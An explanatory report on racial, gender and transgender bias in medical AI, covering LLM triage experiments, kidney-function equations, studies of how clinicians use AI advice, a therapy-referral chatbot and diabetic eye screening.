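Across the five models there were 20 team designs, and all 20 rated the Black versions more urgent than the white ones on average. The gaps were small, from 0.02 to 0.07 of an ESI level. The largest came from a Mistral team that rated the Black version more urgent in 35 of 360 pairs and the white version more urgent in 10, a net difference of about 7 in 100 pairs. Nearly all the designs also rated the Hispanic and Asian versions more urgent than the white ones.

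Wang and colleagues stress that every model had at least one design that widened its gap. Across the 20 designs, discussion widened the gap in 12, narrowed it in seven and left it unchanged in one. But some of these changes are tiny. One Qwen3 gap grew from 0.044 to 0.047, or one decision in 360. The evidence that teams fail to remove the gap is much stronger than the evidence that they widen it.

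### Why a fairness instruction at the last step failed

One of the 120 patients was a 47-year-old man who had a fever two days after a procedure and a history of sudden cardiac arrest. All five copies of Qwen3 assigned level 3 when he was described as white. When he was described as Black, three copies chose level 2 and two chose level 3, but those two switched to level 2 after receiving the others' answers. Either decision looks reasonable on its own, so the difference is visible only when the two are compared.

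The researchers then told the final step to ignore race and judge only the clinical facts. This changed the average gap by no more than about 0.02 in any design, and not consistently towards zero, because race had already influenced the numbers passed on by the five copies. In the fever case, the final step would receive five recommendations of level 2 with no sign that race had affected them, since it would not receive the recommendations for an otherwise identical white patient. Removing the word "Black" from the final step's text failed for the same reason.

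Asking for explanations did not expose the problem either. In a rerun with Qwen3 and Mistral, the Black and white versions received different levels in 62 of 720 pairs. None of the 1,983 written explanations from those runs mentioned race.

When the researchers told every copy to recognise and set aside stereotypes before answering, the gap grew in 17 of the 20 designs. Phi-4's average gap more than doubled, from 0.033 to 0.078. The reason is unclear, but a warning about discrimination may draw attention to race and make the models overcompensate.

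### A team whose members see different patients

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues gave each of the five copies a different version of the patient: white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or with no stated race. The copies discussed the case as before, and the final step used their answers and a description that left out race. In one run, the copies with the Black and Asian versions began at level 3 and the other three at level 4. After two rounds, all five chose level 3.

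The remedy worked best when every copy saw all the others' answers. The final gap between the copy with the Black version and the copy with the white version was then 67% to 94% smaller than in an ordinary team. In the chain, where the five views were never combined, the gap grew in three of the five models.

These percentages measure disagreement within the team, not unequal treatment of patients. The team's final answer can't depend on the patient's stated race, because the team reads the same five versions for every patient. Leaving race out of the text given to every copy is a simpler way to guarantee this, and it was about as accurate in this study. The five-version method might help when other details in a record reveal the patient's race, but the study did not test this.

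### Is more urgent care for Black patients a benefit, a harm or a correction?

More urgent care benefits a patient if the model would otherwise have underestimated how urgent the case was. Wang and colleagues could check this for 60 cases, using the hospital's recorded triage levels.

The models assigned too little urgency more often than too much. With no race in the text, the teams in which every copy saw all the answers undertriaged 37% to 53% of these cases, depending on the model, and overtriaged 6% to 27%. The shift towards more urgency for Black patients therefore corrected some mistakes. In four of the five models, the levels for the Black versions were on average slightly closer to the recorded levels than those for the white versions, though never by more than 0.034 of a level. But all five models also overtriaged the Black versions more often, so some of the extra urgency was needless.

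The shift might also help by correcting for the lower urgency that emergency departments have given Black patients. The recorded levels may be too low for some of those patients, so the comparison may understate the benefit. But nobody has shown that the shift matches the size of the human bias in any hospital, or that it applies to the patients whose urgency staff have underrated. The word "Black" in a case description gives a model no information about how the staff on duty treat Black patients, and in a department that already treats them fairly, the same shift would create a new inequality.

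Wang and colleagues regard the shift as harmful whichever group it favours, because care then depends on who patients are instead of what they need. The shift also uses up limited staff and beds. Suppose ten equally ill patients are waiting for one doctor, who spends 20 minutes with each. If a model moves the last patient to the front, that patient sees the doctor three hours sooner, and the other nine each wait 20 minutes longer. The total waiting time stays the same. The move would be worthwhile if the tenth patient were sicker than the rest, but if race was the only reason for it, the other nine wait longer for no medical benefit.

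Extra care also carries risks for the patient, since an unneeded invasive procedure can cause bleeding or infection. In the study of teams, the models also recommended tests, scans and hospital admission slightly more often when the patient was described as Black, but by less than two percentage points on average for any model. They recommended slightly stronger pain relief too, in contrast to human clinicians' undertreatment of Black patients' pain, but the difference was too small to affect many people.

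Making the models better at recognising urgent cases in everyone would help Black patients more than this shift does. The models undertriaged more than a third of the cases, whereas switching the stated race changed the triage level in about a tenth at most.

### Less empathy for Black and Asian patients

The research reported in The Irish Times' *AI medical tools downplay symptoms in women and ethnic minorities* (2025) found that models played down women's symptoms and gave less compassionate answers to Black and Asian people who asked for mental health support. The headline appears to contradict the findings on urgency because it groups ethnic minorities with women.

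In *Can AI Relate* (2024), Gabriel, Puri and colleagues had GPT-4 guess the race of people posting on Reddit mental health forums from clues such as a hairstyle, then reply to their posts. Software scored the replies for empathy. Scores were 2% to 15% lower for posters GPT-4 guessed were Black, and 5% to 17% lower for those it guessed were Asian, than for white posters or those whose race was unknown.

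These authors had written different posts, so race was not the only thing that varied, and the researchers also ran a paired test. They took 11 posts that gave no clue to the author's race and added text that either stated it or hinted at it. GPT-4's replies then scored about 0.50 on average for Black authors and 0.51 for white authors, on a scale from 0 to 2. Replies by people recruited online differed slightly more, at about 0.41 and 0.46.

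The gap in the real posts may therefore come more from what the posters wrote about, or how they wrote it, than from their perceived race. A less empathetic reply is still worse for the person who gets it. But when two clinical psychologists compared replies to 50 posts, they generally found GPT-4's more empathetic than those of other forum members. So a Black poster might get a less empathetic reply from GPT-4 than a white poster would, but a more empathetic one than other forum members would have written. Telling GPT-4 to take the poster's race, gender and age into account removed its significant gaps, whereas a fairness instruction had failed to remove the gap in triage.

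A patient's writing style can affect a model's medical advice as well as its tone. The Irish Times article describes research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which models were 7% to 9% more likely to advise patients against seeking care if the patients' messages contained typos, informal language or uncertain phrasing, even though the clinical content was the same. This could disadvantage people who speak English as a second language, even if they never mention their race or ethnicity.

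### How both patterns can be true

A model can give Black patients both more urgent triage and less sympathetic replies, because urgency and warmth are different outcomes. For instance, a curt message can still recommend going to hospital immediately.

The experiments also present race in different ways. In most triage tests, researchers add the word "Black" to an otherwise identical text. Models may associate that word with a higher risk of illness. *Same child, different risk* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found such an association in seven recent models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most rated Black and Hispanic children as more likely to develop obesity than white children, although the questions stated that all other conditions were equal. Obesity is more common among Black and Hispanic children in the United States, so the models may have applied a population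 average even though the comparison was meant to exclude the causes of that difference.

A real patient's message may not mention race, but its style can still change the advice. The same Black patient could therefore get more urgent advice from a hospital model reading a tidy case summary, and less urgent advice from a chatbot reading an informal message sent from home.

Some results are hard to classify as either more or less care. The three Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested suggested referral to another hospital more often for ethnic minority patients than for Han Chinese patients. The researchers interpret this as a possible refusal to treat, but a referral can also give a patient access to a better-equipped hospital.

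### Studies that found no difference

The systematic review that describes Zack's audit reports racial or ethnic bias in 10 of 11 studies, but its table lists three of the 11 as finding no significant racial bias. Two of these examined GPT-4's diagnoses, and the third examined healthcare texts written by GPT-3.5. The reviewers also warn that researchers publish null results less often, so the true share of such results may be higher.

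In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, the model's suggestions for a patient with chest pain also did not vary with the stated race or gender, but the trial used only one case. In the Chinese study, changing the patient's ethnicity altered the rank of the most likely diagnosis in 7 of 19 cases, with no consistent advantage for either group.

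Null results for diagnosis don't rule out a difference in urgency, because a model can identify an illness equally well in everyone and still vary in how soon it recommends getting help. Omar's team measured an increase of one or two percentage points in urgent ratings across 500 cases and nine models, and small studies would usually miss an effect of that size.

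## How do these systems treat transgender, non-binary and intersex patients?

Most audits of medical AI compare women with men, using the sex marker in the patient's record. That marker can be misleading for transgender people, whose gender differs from the sex they were assigned at birth, and for intersex people, whose chromosomes, hormones or anatomy don't fit the usual definitions of female or male. Non-binary people, who don't identify simply as women or men, often have no accurate option to choose.

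A case that didn't involve AI shows what can go wrong. A 32-year-old transgender man went to an American emergency department with severe, intermittent abdominal pain. His record listed him as male. He told the triage nurse that he was transgender, that he had "peed himself" and that a home pregnancy test had been positive. She ordered a blood test for pregnancy, but attributed his high blood pressure to his having stopped taking his tablets and rated him non-urgent. Several hours later, a doctor found that he was in labour and that the umbilical cord had slipped out ahead of the baby, which can cut off its oxygen. The baby was stillborn. Stroumsa, Roberts and colleagues (2019), in *The Power and Limits of Classification*, argue that a woman with the same symptoms would almost surely have received more urgent care, and that an earlier examination might have prevented the death.

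The sex marker was only part of the cause, because the nurse knew that Sam was transgender but had no clear framework for assessing a man who might be pregnant. Software that reads only the marker would have even less information than she did.

### One field for several facts

The "sex" field in a patient's record may contain their sex assigned at birth, legal sex or gender identity, and researchers who train a model on the data usually can't tell which. Albert and Delano (2022), in *Sex Trouble*, call this problem "sex confusion". They also describe two related mistakes, "sex obsession" (assuming that sex assigned at birth is the relevant fact for most purposes) and "sex/gender slippage" (treating sex and gender as interchangeable).

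One of Albert and Delano's examples is a 2017 model of suicide risk in which gender was a significant predictor, although the hospital system started collecting gender identity only that year. Transgender people have a higher risk of suicide, but a model can't learn this from a field that doesn't identify them. None of the machine learning papers on health records that Albert and Delano found explained how the hospital had collected its sex data.

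A patient's recorded sex can even change for reasons unrelated to their sex or gender. In *Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity Data in Oncology*, a US interview study, participants described clinicians temporarily changing it so that insurance would cover a scan or treatment.

Different clinical questions depend on different facts:

| Question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Could the patient be pregnant? | Reproductive organs |
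| Does the patient need cervical screening? | Whether the patient has a cervix |
| What does a creatinine result mean for the kidneys? | Muscle mass, which testosterone can increase |
| How likely is an inherited disease such as haemophilia? | Chromosomes and family history |
| How should staff address the patient? | Gender identity |

For most people, the marker predicts all of these fairly well. It predicts hormone levels less reliably, even among cisgender people, whose gender matches their sex assigned at birth. For example, women have much less oestrogen after the menopause, but their marker is still "female".

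### Which way does the error run?

Take a hypothetical 35-year-old transgender man with a creatinine level of 1.3 mg/dl. The race-free kidney equation has separate versions for men and women, which NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults*, a page from the US government's kidney research institute, sets out. They give:

*Male: eGFR = 142 × (1.3/0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^35 = 73*

*Female: eGFR = 142 × (1.3/0.7)^−1.200 × 0.9938^35 × 1.012 = 55*

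The female version gives a result about a quarter lower. It assumes that the patient has less muscle and therefore interprets the same creatinine level as a sign of weaker kidneys. Suppose that doctors halve the dose of a certain drug when eGFR is below 60, which is also the threshold for chronic kidney disease. The error could then go either way:

| | Record lists "female" (eGFR 55) | Record lists "male" (eGFR 73) |
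|---|---|---|
| True kidney function is 73 | Dose too low, false sign of kidney disease | Correct dose |
| True kidney function is 55 | Correct dose | Dose too high, kidney disease missed |

If a transgender man has never taken testosterone, the female version is probably the better guess, because updating a legal document doesn't affect his muscles. If he does take it, the evidence conflicts on which version is better.

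*Effects of gender affirming hormone therapy with testosterone on renal function* (Tienforti, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2025) pooled data on 407 people who had taken testosterone for a year. Their eGFR, calculated with the female version of the equation, had fallen by an average of 17 points. A second blood marker of kidney function had not changed, so the likely cause was extra muscle rather than kidney damage. *The differential effects of sex hormone therapy on kidney function* (Collister and Levin, 2025) discusses a study that measured kidney filtration directly in 21 people before they started testosterone and three months later. Their filtration had not changed, although some markers of kidney injury had risen. These results suggest that the female version of the equation can make a transgender man's kidneys look worse than they are.

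But *Glomerular filtration rate estimation in transgender and gender-diverse adults* (Turino Miranda, Dumanski and colleagues, 2024) compared estimates with direct measurements in 24 people taking hormones and found that the female version of the equation was more accurate for transgender men. The table shows the equation's output for each group's median age and creatinine level, next to the median measured value.

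| | Female version | Male version | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 transgender men | 90 | 120 | 91 |
| 14 transgender women | 98 | 122 | 99 |

The female version was closer for both groups, so neither sex assigned at birth nor gender identity was the better choice for everyone. The female version may have been closer because the equation overestimates kidney function in healthy young adults, which would favour whichever version gives the lower number. The study was too small to settle the question, and none of the participants had kidney disease.

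Using cystatin C to estimate kidney function can partly avoid the problem of choosing which sex to enter. Turino Miranda and colleagues found that estimates from cystatin C depended less on the sex entered, and NIDDK recommends adding the test when an estimate is close to a critical threshold.

For pregnancy, recording a transgender man as "male" is more dangerous than recording him as "female". A system that rules out pregnancy in men would miss a case like Sam's, whereas "female" would at worst prompt an unnecessary test for a man who has had his uterus removed. Agrawal, Kanin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Late Diagnosis of Pregnancy in a Transmasculine Patient on Testosterone* that testosterone often stops periods but isn't reliable contraception, and that it can harm a fetus.

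A transgender man who can become pregnant may need the male threshold for a troponin test, which checks for heart damage. *High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin I Following Gender-Affirming Hormone Therapy in Transgender Adults* (Cheung, Bretherton and colleagues, 2025) found that after a year of testosterone, transgender men's troponin levels were well above those of cisgender women and not significantly different from those of cisgender men. The confidence intervals were wide, and all the participants were healthy. Still, recording a transgender man as male may be right for interpreting his troponin test but wrong for assessing his pregnancy risk, so changing the sex listed in his record can't solve the problem.

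### Would more fields help?

Albert and Delano recommend that developers distinguish sex assigned at birth from current sex, and use an inventory of the patient's organs and hormone information where these matter. They also recommend that developers explain where their data came from, and test a model most rigorously if it will make decisions without a clinician. Stroumsa and colleagues advise hospitals to record sex at birth, gender identity and legal sex separately. They say patients should be able to change their legal sex marker, because the marker can affect their safety, housing and insurance.

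More detailed records would help with screening. *Towards Best-Practice Healthcare for Transgender Patients*, an audit of two British general practices, found that fewer than a fifth of patients who had changed their gender marker had appropriate reminders for screening that the system would not offer them automatically.

But extra information is useful only if software and staff act on it. In the oncology interviews, some staff received so many pop-up alerts that they dismissed them unread. At one cancer centre, this led someone to order a pregnancy test for a transgender woman.

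### Language models and LGBTQIA+ health

A language model can read a patient's own description, so it doesn't have to rely on a single field in the patient's record. Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*, tested how well four models used such information. They wrote 21 prompts that mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity or a related health topic, and 17 matching versions that did not. Medically trained reviewers judged the answers.

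Depending on the model, 43% to 62% of answers to the LGBTQIA+ prompts were inappropriate, compared with 47% to 65% of answers to the other prompts. The most common reason an answer was inappropriate in both sets was inaccuracy, which included misleading omissions.

The two sets of answers differed more in the types of mistakes than in the totals. Errors in the matching versions tended to involve details of clinical guidelines, but some answers to the LGBTQIA+ prompts made no sense. Gemini 1.5 Flash's advice to a transgender man was to freeze sperm before taking testosterone because the drug would suppress his sperm production. A man who relied on this answer might not learn that he could freeze his eggs. One Claude 3 Haiku answer included the false claim that surgery to construct a penis could make eGFR, an estimate of kidney function, less accurate. The model also listed borderline personality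 disorder first among possible diagnoses for a transfeminine patient, but did not list it for the man in the matching case.

The similar totals are weak evidence of equal treatment. The researchers ran each of the 21 prompts only once, and a single answer changes a model's rate by almost five percentage points. The reviewers were also looking specifically for anti-LGBTQIA+ bias, partly by comparing the paired answers, so they were more likely to find it in the LGBTQIA+ versions. Only nine of the prompts concerned transgender people or their care. One was about a non-binary patient, one was about an intersex patient, and the other ten were about sexual orientation or asexuality. The models date from May 2024, so newer ones may not make the same mistakes.

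### When is a mental health referral helpful?

*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 100 invented cases of digestive complaints. Each case had one version without a patient background and 33 with one. Each model answered four questions about every version, for a total of 136,000 answers.

The odds that the models recommended a mental health assessment were 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women as for patients with no stated background (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.84). For example, if the models recommended an assessment for 20% of patients with no stated background, they would recommend one for about 27% of Black transgender women. For Black transgender men, the odds were 1.44 times as high.

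These comparisons varied race and gender identity together, so they don't isolate the effect of being transgender. The ratios were also similar for low-income patients (1.49) and unemployed patients (1.48), so the models may have been reacting to signs of disadvantage in general.

Referring transgender patients more often can be justified if a larger share of them need it. Suppose that 30 in 100 transgender patients at a clinic have depression, compared with 10 in 100 other patients, and that a short questionnaire detects 80% of cases. If the clinic gave everyone the questionnaire, it would correctly refer 24 of every 100 transgender patients and 8 of every 100 others. This threefold difference would be beneficial because it would be based on the patients' own answers. If the clinic instead referred every transgender patient without using the questionnaire, it would refer all 30 who were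 depressed but also the 70 who weren't.

A patient's choice also matters. A chatbot that lets people refer themselves for mental health treatment has increased referrals among non-binary people, who were seeking that help.

An unrequested referral, by contrast, can stigmatise a patient who came about something else, or distract from the complaint. For instance, a transgender woman who sought help for blood in her stool might not seek care next time. Chang and colleagues cite a survey in which 18% of LGBTQ Americans had avoided healthcare for fear of mistreatment.

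Levartovsky and colleagues asked about tests, endoscopy and mental health separately, so a model could recommend both a mental health assessment and a physical examination. But they mainly compared the results with the version without a background, not with a doctor's judgement of what each patient needed, so the comparison can't show how many of the extra referrals were unnecessary. The emergency study by Omar and colleagues did use doctors' judgements, and it found that models recommended far too many assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups.

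Both studies may exaggerate what would happen with real notes. Chang and colleagues point out that such tests often mention the patient's identity in the first line, and they found that models gave too much weight to information near the start. A doctor's note might mention the patient's identity only in the social history.

### Why audits leave these patients out

About 1 in 200 American adults identify as transgender (Irwig, 2020, *Which reference range should we use for transgender and gender diverse patients?*), so an audit of 10,000 typical patients would include about 50 transgender patients. If a tenth of those 50 had the disease, the model would have only five cases to detect. Even if it detected all five, the 95% confidence interval for its false negative rate among transgender patients would run from 0% to 52%.

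The audit might also be unable to identify most of the 50 transgender patients. *Health-Outcomes and Epidemiologic Research of Transgender Patients Requires Simple, Meaningful Diagnostic Codes* cites a study of the first year of a US mandate to record gender identity. The information was missing for 63% of patients, and another 9% chose not to give it. If transgender patients' records were equally incomplete, the audit could identify only about 14 of the 50, of whom one or two would be ill.

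Some databases have no separate field for gender identity. *Leveraging electronic health records to identify risk factors for recurrent pregnancy loss* describes a widely used research format with a single gender column, which often holds biological sex and has two standard values. The researchers therefore included anyone with a recorded pregnancy, regardless of the value in that column, and searched the records for other signs that a patient was transgender or non-binary.

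Patients can have good reasons to keep this information out of their records. The review *Prenatal care and transgenderism* reports that some hide that they are transgender to avoid discrimination or being refused care. Software could try to infer it from prescriptions and notes, but this might expose what a patient had chosen to conceal. *Accounting for diversity in AI for medicine* (Fosch-Villaronga, Drukarch and colleagues, 2022) also warns that systems that infer gender often get it wrong.

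One model predicts who might benefit from drugs to prevent HIV. Albert and Delano report that it failed to identify any cases among patients listed as female. It could therefore overlook a transgender woman at high risk if her record listed her as female. The developers couldn't measure the model's accuracy by gender identity because too few transgender patients had new HIV diagnoses.

An audit that compares only "female" with "male" patients averages transgender patients' results into those two groups, which can hide poor results for them. Suppose a model misses 10% of ill cisgender women and 50% of ill transgender patients listed as female, and that these transgender patients are 1 in 200 of all ill patients listed as female. The miss rate for the whole group would be 10.2%, barely higher than the rate for cisgender women. Equal results for women and men are therefore almost no evidence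 of how a system treats transgender or non-binary patients. To call its effect on them neutral, researchers would have to deliberately recruit enough of these patients, with their consent, and show that any gap is too small to matter.

There is almost no evidence on how these systems treat intersex patients. Albert and Delano cite estimates that 1.7% to 4% of the population is intersex, so rarity alone doesn't explain the lack of evidence, although the figure depends heavily on which conditions count. Among these studies, only Chang and colleagues tested an intersex patient, in a single case where a woman with androgen insensitivity syndrome asked about painkillers for her knee. The syndrome was irrelevant to her question, so the case can't show how a model would handle a decision that depends on it.

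A woman with complete androgen insensitivity syndrome has XY chromosomes and testes inside her body, but no uterus or cervix. A system that relied on "female" in her record might recommend cervical screening or a pregnancy test that she doesn't need. Recording her as male would misstate her gender and most of her visible anatomy. Nobody knows how often medical AI systems make such mistakes or whether they harm patients.

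## What happens to care when doctors and patients use these systems?

In a clinic, a doctor can ignore a biased recommendation, correct it or make its effect worse, and a patient may miss the appointment it leads to. For example, doctors who could override the score that used cost as a proxy for illness did little to correct it. Paired tests don't measure these effects because nobody acts on the model's answer.

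Even a system that treats everyone equally can lead to unequal care, because some doctors and patients make better use of it than others. A system can also improve care for everyone without narrowing the gap between groups. Suppose doctors spot a disease in 60 of 100 ill men and 50 of 100 ill women. If a system adds ten to each figure, the gap stays the same. If it raises the figures to 75 and 60, women are better off than before but further behind men.

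### Advice on a case of chest pain

*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* tested 50 American doctors. Each watched a video of a patient who had felt tired and short of breath after a walk. The script was always the same, but half the doctors saw a white man and half a Black woman. None knew that the patient's race and sex varied as part of the experiment. The doctors answered four multiple-choice questions about urgency, risk and treatment. After each answer, they could consult advice from GPT-4 and change their answer.

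The average score rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. The advice improved decisions about both patients and left the gap almost unchanged, at about 15 percentage points. The gap favoured the Black woman, although an earlier study with the same videos had found bias in the other direction. The researchers suggest that doctors may have taken more care because someone was watching them, or that this kind of bias is not consistent.

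Much of the improvement came from the question about urgency. At first, 12% of the doctors chose the right answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% wanted a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have waited a week to see the patient again. Most doctors underestimated the urgency, whichever patient they saw.

The researchers conclude that AI advice can improve care without adding bias, but they tested only one case, and the prepared advice on the first two questions was identical for both patients. The experiment therefore shows how doctors use good, even-handed advice, not whether they would notice biased advice. With 25 doctors per patient, it could also have missed a moderate change in the gap. GPT-4's advice was also inconsistent, as it sometimes recommended the stress test instead of the emergency department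 when the researchers repeated their prompts in May 2024.

### Skin disease on light and dark skin

AI advice that is equally accurate for all groups of patients can still help some more than others. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) describes an online experiment in which 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors looked at photographs of skin diseases and named up to three possible diagnoses for each. They then saw a suggestion from an AI system, which they could put first, add to their list or ignore. The system was right for 47% of the images and about equally accurate for all skin tones. Some doctors instead saw suggestions from a version whose accuracy the researchers had artificially raised to 84%, to imitate future systems.

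Before they saw a suggestion, the dermatologists' first diagnosis was right five percentage points less often for dark skin than for light skin. For the primary care doctors, the difference was three points. On the eight main diseases, the ordinary system raised the dermatologists' accuracy from 27% to 36% and the primary care doctors' from 13% to 22%. But the primary care doctors improved more on light skin than on dark skin, which widened their gap by five points. The dermatologists' gap did not grow significantly.

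Patients with dark skin probably still benefited, because the primary care doctors' average gain of nine points was larger than the five-point difference. Withholding the system to keep the gap small would be levelling down, since it would probably leave patients with dark skin worse off too.

Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists know less about which diagnoses they can rule out on dark skin, so they are worse at judging whether the classifier's suggestion fits. The rash of Lyme disease, for example, is typically red or pink on light skin but can look brown, black or purple on dark skin. Two-thirds of the primary care doctors said their training had not prepared them well enough to diagnose skin disease in non-white patients. If this explanation is right, training the doctors might close the gap, but making the classifier fairer would not, because it was already about equally accurate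 on light and dark skin. However, the doctors in the experiment saw only a single photograph of each case, whereas in a clinic they could also ask questions and examine the patient.

### Advice worded as an order or as a flag

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) examines what people do with biased advice. The team deliberately trained a language model, using about 2,000 short sentences, to recommend calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men in a mental health crisis.

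In the experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 other people read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line. For each call, they chose whether to send medical help or the police, and they were told to send the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers assigned the man's race and religion at random, so the same call could be about a white man for one participant and a Black man for another.

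One group had no AI advice. Others received the model's advice, worded either as an order to call for police help or as a flag that the call carried a risk of violence. The table shows the odds of calling the police for Black men relative to white men, and for Muslim men relative to men whose religion the summary didn't mention.

| | No AI | Biased model, order | Biased model, flag |
|---|---|---|---|
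| Clinicians, Black men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim men | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Other participants, Black men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Other participants, Muslim men | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the odds ratios for orders differ significantly from 1. If clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, for example, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40% of Black men. Clinical experience did little to prevent such differences. The extra calls could harm patients, since sending the police to a nonviolent crisis can put the person at risk.

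The difference between 1.54 for orders and 1.12 for flags could be due to chance, because the confidence intervals overlap widely (1.06 to 2.25 and 0.76 to 1.65). Better evidence for flags comes from how often clinicians followed the biased model. An order to call the police nearly tripled the odds that clinicians would do so (2.82), whereas a flag had no clear effect (0.87). This may be because the biased model recommended calling the police more often overall, which clinicians may have found unreasonable.

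Flags also weaken the influence of good advice. When the model was unbiased, telling clinicians to call the police multiplied their odds of doing so by 2.74, but a flag multiplied them by only 1.57. Among the other participants, even the unbiased model's flags had no clear effect.

The button layout in the skin disease experiment involved a similar trade-off. When the button for keeping their own diagnosis came first instead of last, dermatologists' final top diagnosis was correct 12 percentage points less often. For primary care doctors, the drop was seven points. A design that makes advice easier to ignore protects patients from a bad model but loses some of the benefit of a good one.

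The doctors in that experiment replaced a correct first diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. They gave their first diagnosis before they saw the suggestion, whereas participants in the police experiment read the advice together with the call. This difference in timing may partly explain why the participants in the police experiment were easier to mislead, although the two groups also faced very different decisions.

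### A chatbot that helps people ask for therapy

AI can also affect who reaches a clinician. In England, people with anxiety or depression can refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, a national programme of psychological treatment, usually through an online form. Some services have added a chatbot, Limbic Access, to their websites. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* explains that the chatbot collects the required details in a conversation, along with answers to symptom questionnaires, and attaches them to the referral.

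The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?* describes Habicht and colleagues' study of about 129,400 patients. The study compared 14 services that adopted the chatbot with 14 similar services that used an online form, over the three months before and after the launch. The table shows the change in referrals.

| | Services with the chatbot | Matched services |
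|---|---|---|
| All patients | +15% | +6% |
| Non-binary patients | +179% | −5% |
| Asian and Asian British patients | +39% | +8% |
| Black and Black British patients | +40% | +4% |

The published totals for the chatbot services, 30,690 referrals before and 36,070 after, give a rise of 17.5%, not 15%. This doesn't affect the conclusion that referrals rose overall, and rose faster among groups that often struggle to get mental health care. Waiting times did not change significantly more than in the matched services, so the extra patients don't seem to have delayed treatment for others, at least in the first three months.

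A group whose referrals rise faster can still have less access to care. Suppose a service gets 10 referrals per 1,000 Black residents and 20 per 1,000 white residents, and both groups need therapy equally often. If referrals rise by 40% for Black residents and 15% for white residents, the rates become 14 and 23, so the gap shrinks only from 10 to 9. The 179% rise for non-binary patients may also represent few people if few had been referred before, and part of it could come from better recording of gender, since the chatbot asks for demographic details.

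Services chose whether to adopt the chatbot, so other differences between them may have contributed to the rise. The researchers also work for the company that sells it, according to their own account in Springer Nature Communities, *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*. They attribute the larger effect on minorities mainly to the absence of a human and to the chatbot's ability to help people recognise that they need treatment. In users' feedback, gender minorities mentioned the absence of a human more often than women and men did, and Asian and Black users mentioned recognising their need for treatment more often than white users did. But the comments averaged only 51 characters, so they are weak evidence of users' reasons.

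Sin (2024), in *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals*, points out that the ordinary online form doesn't involve a human either, and suggests that the chatbot's encouragement may have kept people from abandoning a long list of questions. Sin also asks what happened to the patients afterwards, because a referral does not guarantee good treatment or recovery, and more referrals could just move the bottleneck to a later stage of care. The chatbot does nothing for people who can't or won't use the internet, including some of those in greatest need.

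### Eye screening for people with diabetes

Diabetes can damage the retina for years before a patient notices, so guidelines recommend regular eye exams. Many patients never have these exams, partly because they require another appointment. In 2018 the FDA authorised an AI system that reads photographs of the retina during an ordinary clinic visit and gives a result without an eye specialist.

Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, tested such exams in a randomised trial of 164 people aged 8 to 21. Of the 58 Black participants, 22 had never had a diabetic eye exam, compared with 6 of the 86 white participants. Much of this difference seems to reflect how long participants had had diabetes. The researchers gave one group the AI exam on the spot. They referred the other group to an eye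 specialist and explained why the exam mattered.

All 81 participants in the AI group had the exam, whatever their race. Only 18 of 82 in the referral group had one within six months. The AI group's exam was part of the visit, which helps explain the 100% rate and is also the system's practical advantage.

The trial is better evidence of a gain for everyone than of a narrower racial gap. The referral group had more white than Black members, yet ten Black and six white participants had the exam. Ordinary referral therefore did not leave Black participants with a lower exam rate than white participants in this trial.

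Huang, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*, compared clinics that introduced the AI exam between 2019 and 2021 with clinics that did not. They used the records of more than 17,000 adults with diabetes at Johns Hopkins Medicine, a health system in Maryland. The table shows the share of patients who had their yearly eye exam.

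| | AI clinics, 2019 | AI clinics, 2021 | Other clinics, 2019 | Other clinics, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 45.5% | 57.4% | 40.9% | 39.7% |
| White patients | 45.7% | 51.0% | 40.5% | 40.4% |
| Asian patients | 61.1% | 60.9% | 43.4% | 41.3% |
| Women | 47.3% | 54.3% | 41.0% | 40.9% |
| Men | 44.6% | 54.8% | 39.9% | 39.6% |

Rates at the AI clinics rose for women and men, and the small gap between them almost disappeared. Whether racial gaps narrowed depends on which groups one compares. Huang and colleagues emphasise that the gap between Asian and Black patients shrank from 15.6 percentage points to 3.5. But Black and white patients at these clinics had started level, and by 2021 the rate for Black patients was six points higher.

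That new difference may be good, since Black patients with type 2 diabetes are more likely to develop retinal damage. White patients weren't made worse off, because their rate rose too. Still, the guidelines recommend a yearly exam for everyone with diabetes, and about half of the white patients did not have one.

Some of the groups were too small to support any conclusion. The paper highlights a 19-percentage-point rise among Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, but this was a change from 4 of 15 patients to 6 of 13. The clinics were also not assigned at random. Patients at the AI clinics had lower incomes on average, and the comparison spans the pandemic, although the researchers adjusted the overall result for income and other differences.

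### Do patients go to the next appointment?

An eye exam protects a patient's sight only if someone treats the damage it finds. In the trial with young people, the AI system reported disease in 25 participants, and 16 of them saw an eye specialist within six months. The nine who did not were more likely to be Black or on Medicaid, though the numbers were too small to be conclusive. A system can therefore give every group the same exam while some groups remain less likely to get follow-up care.

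Some of these appointments were unnecessary. A retina specialist's review put the system's sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 78.9%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 positive results were false alarms.

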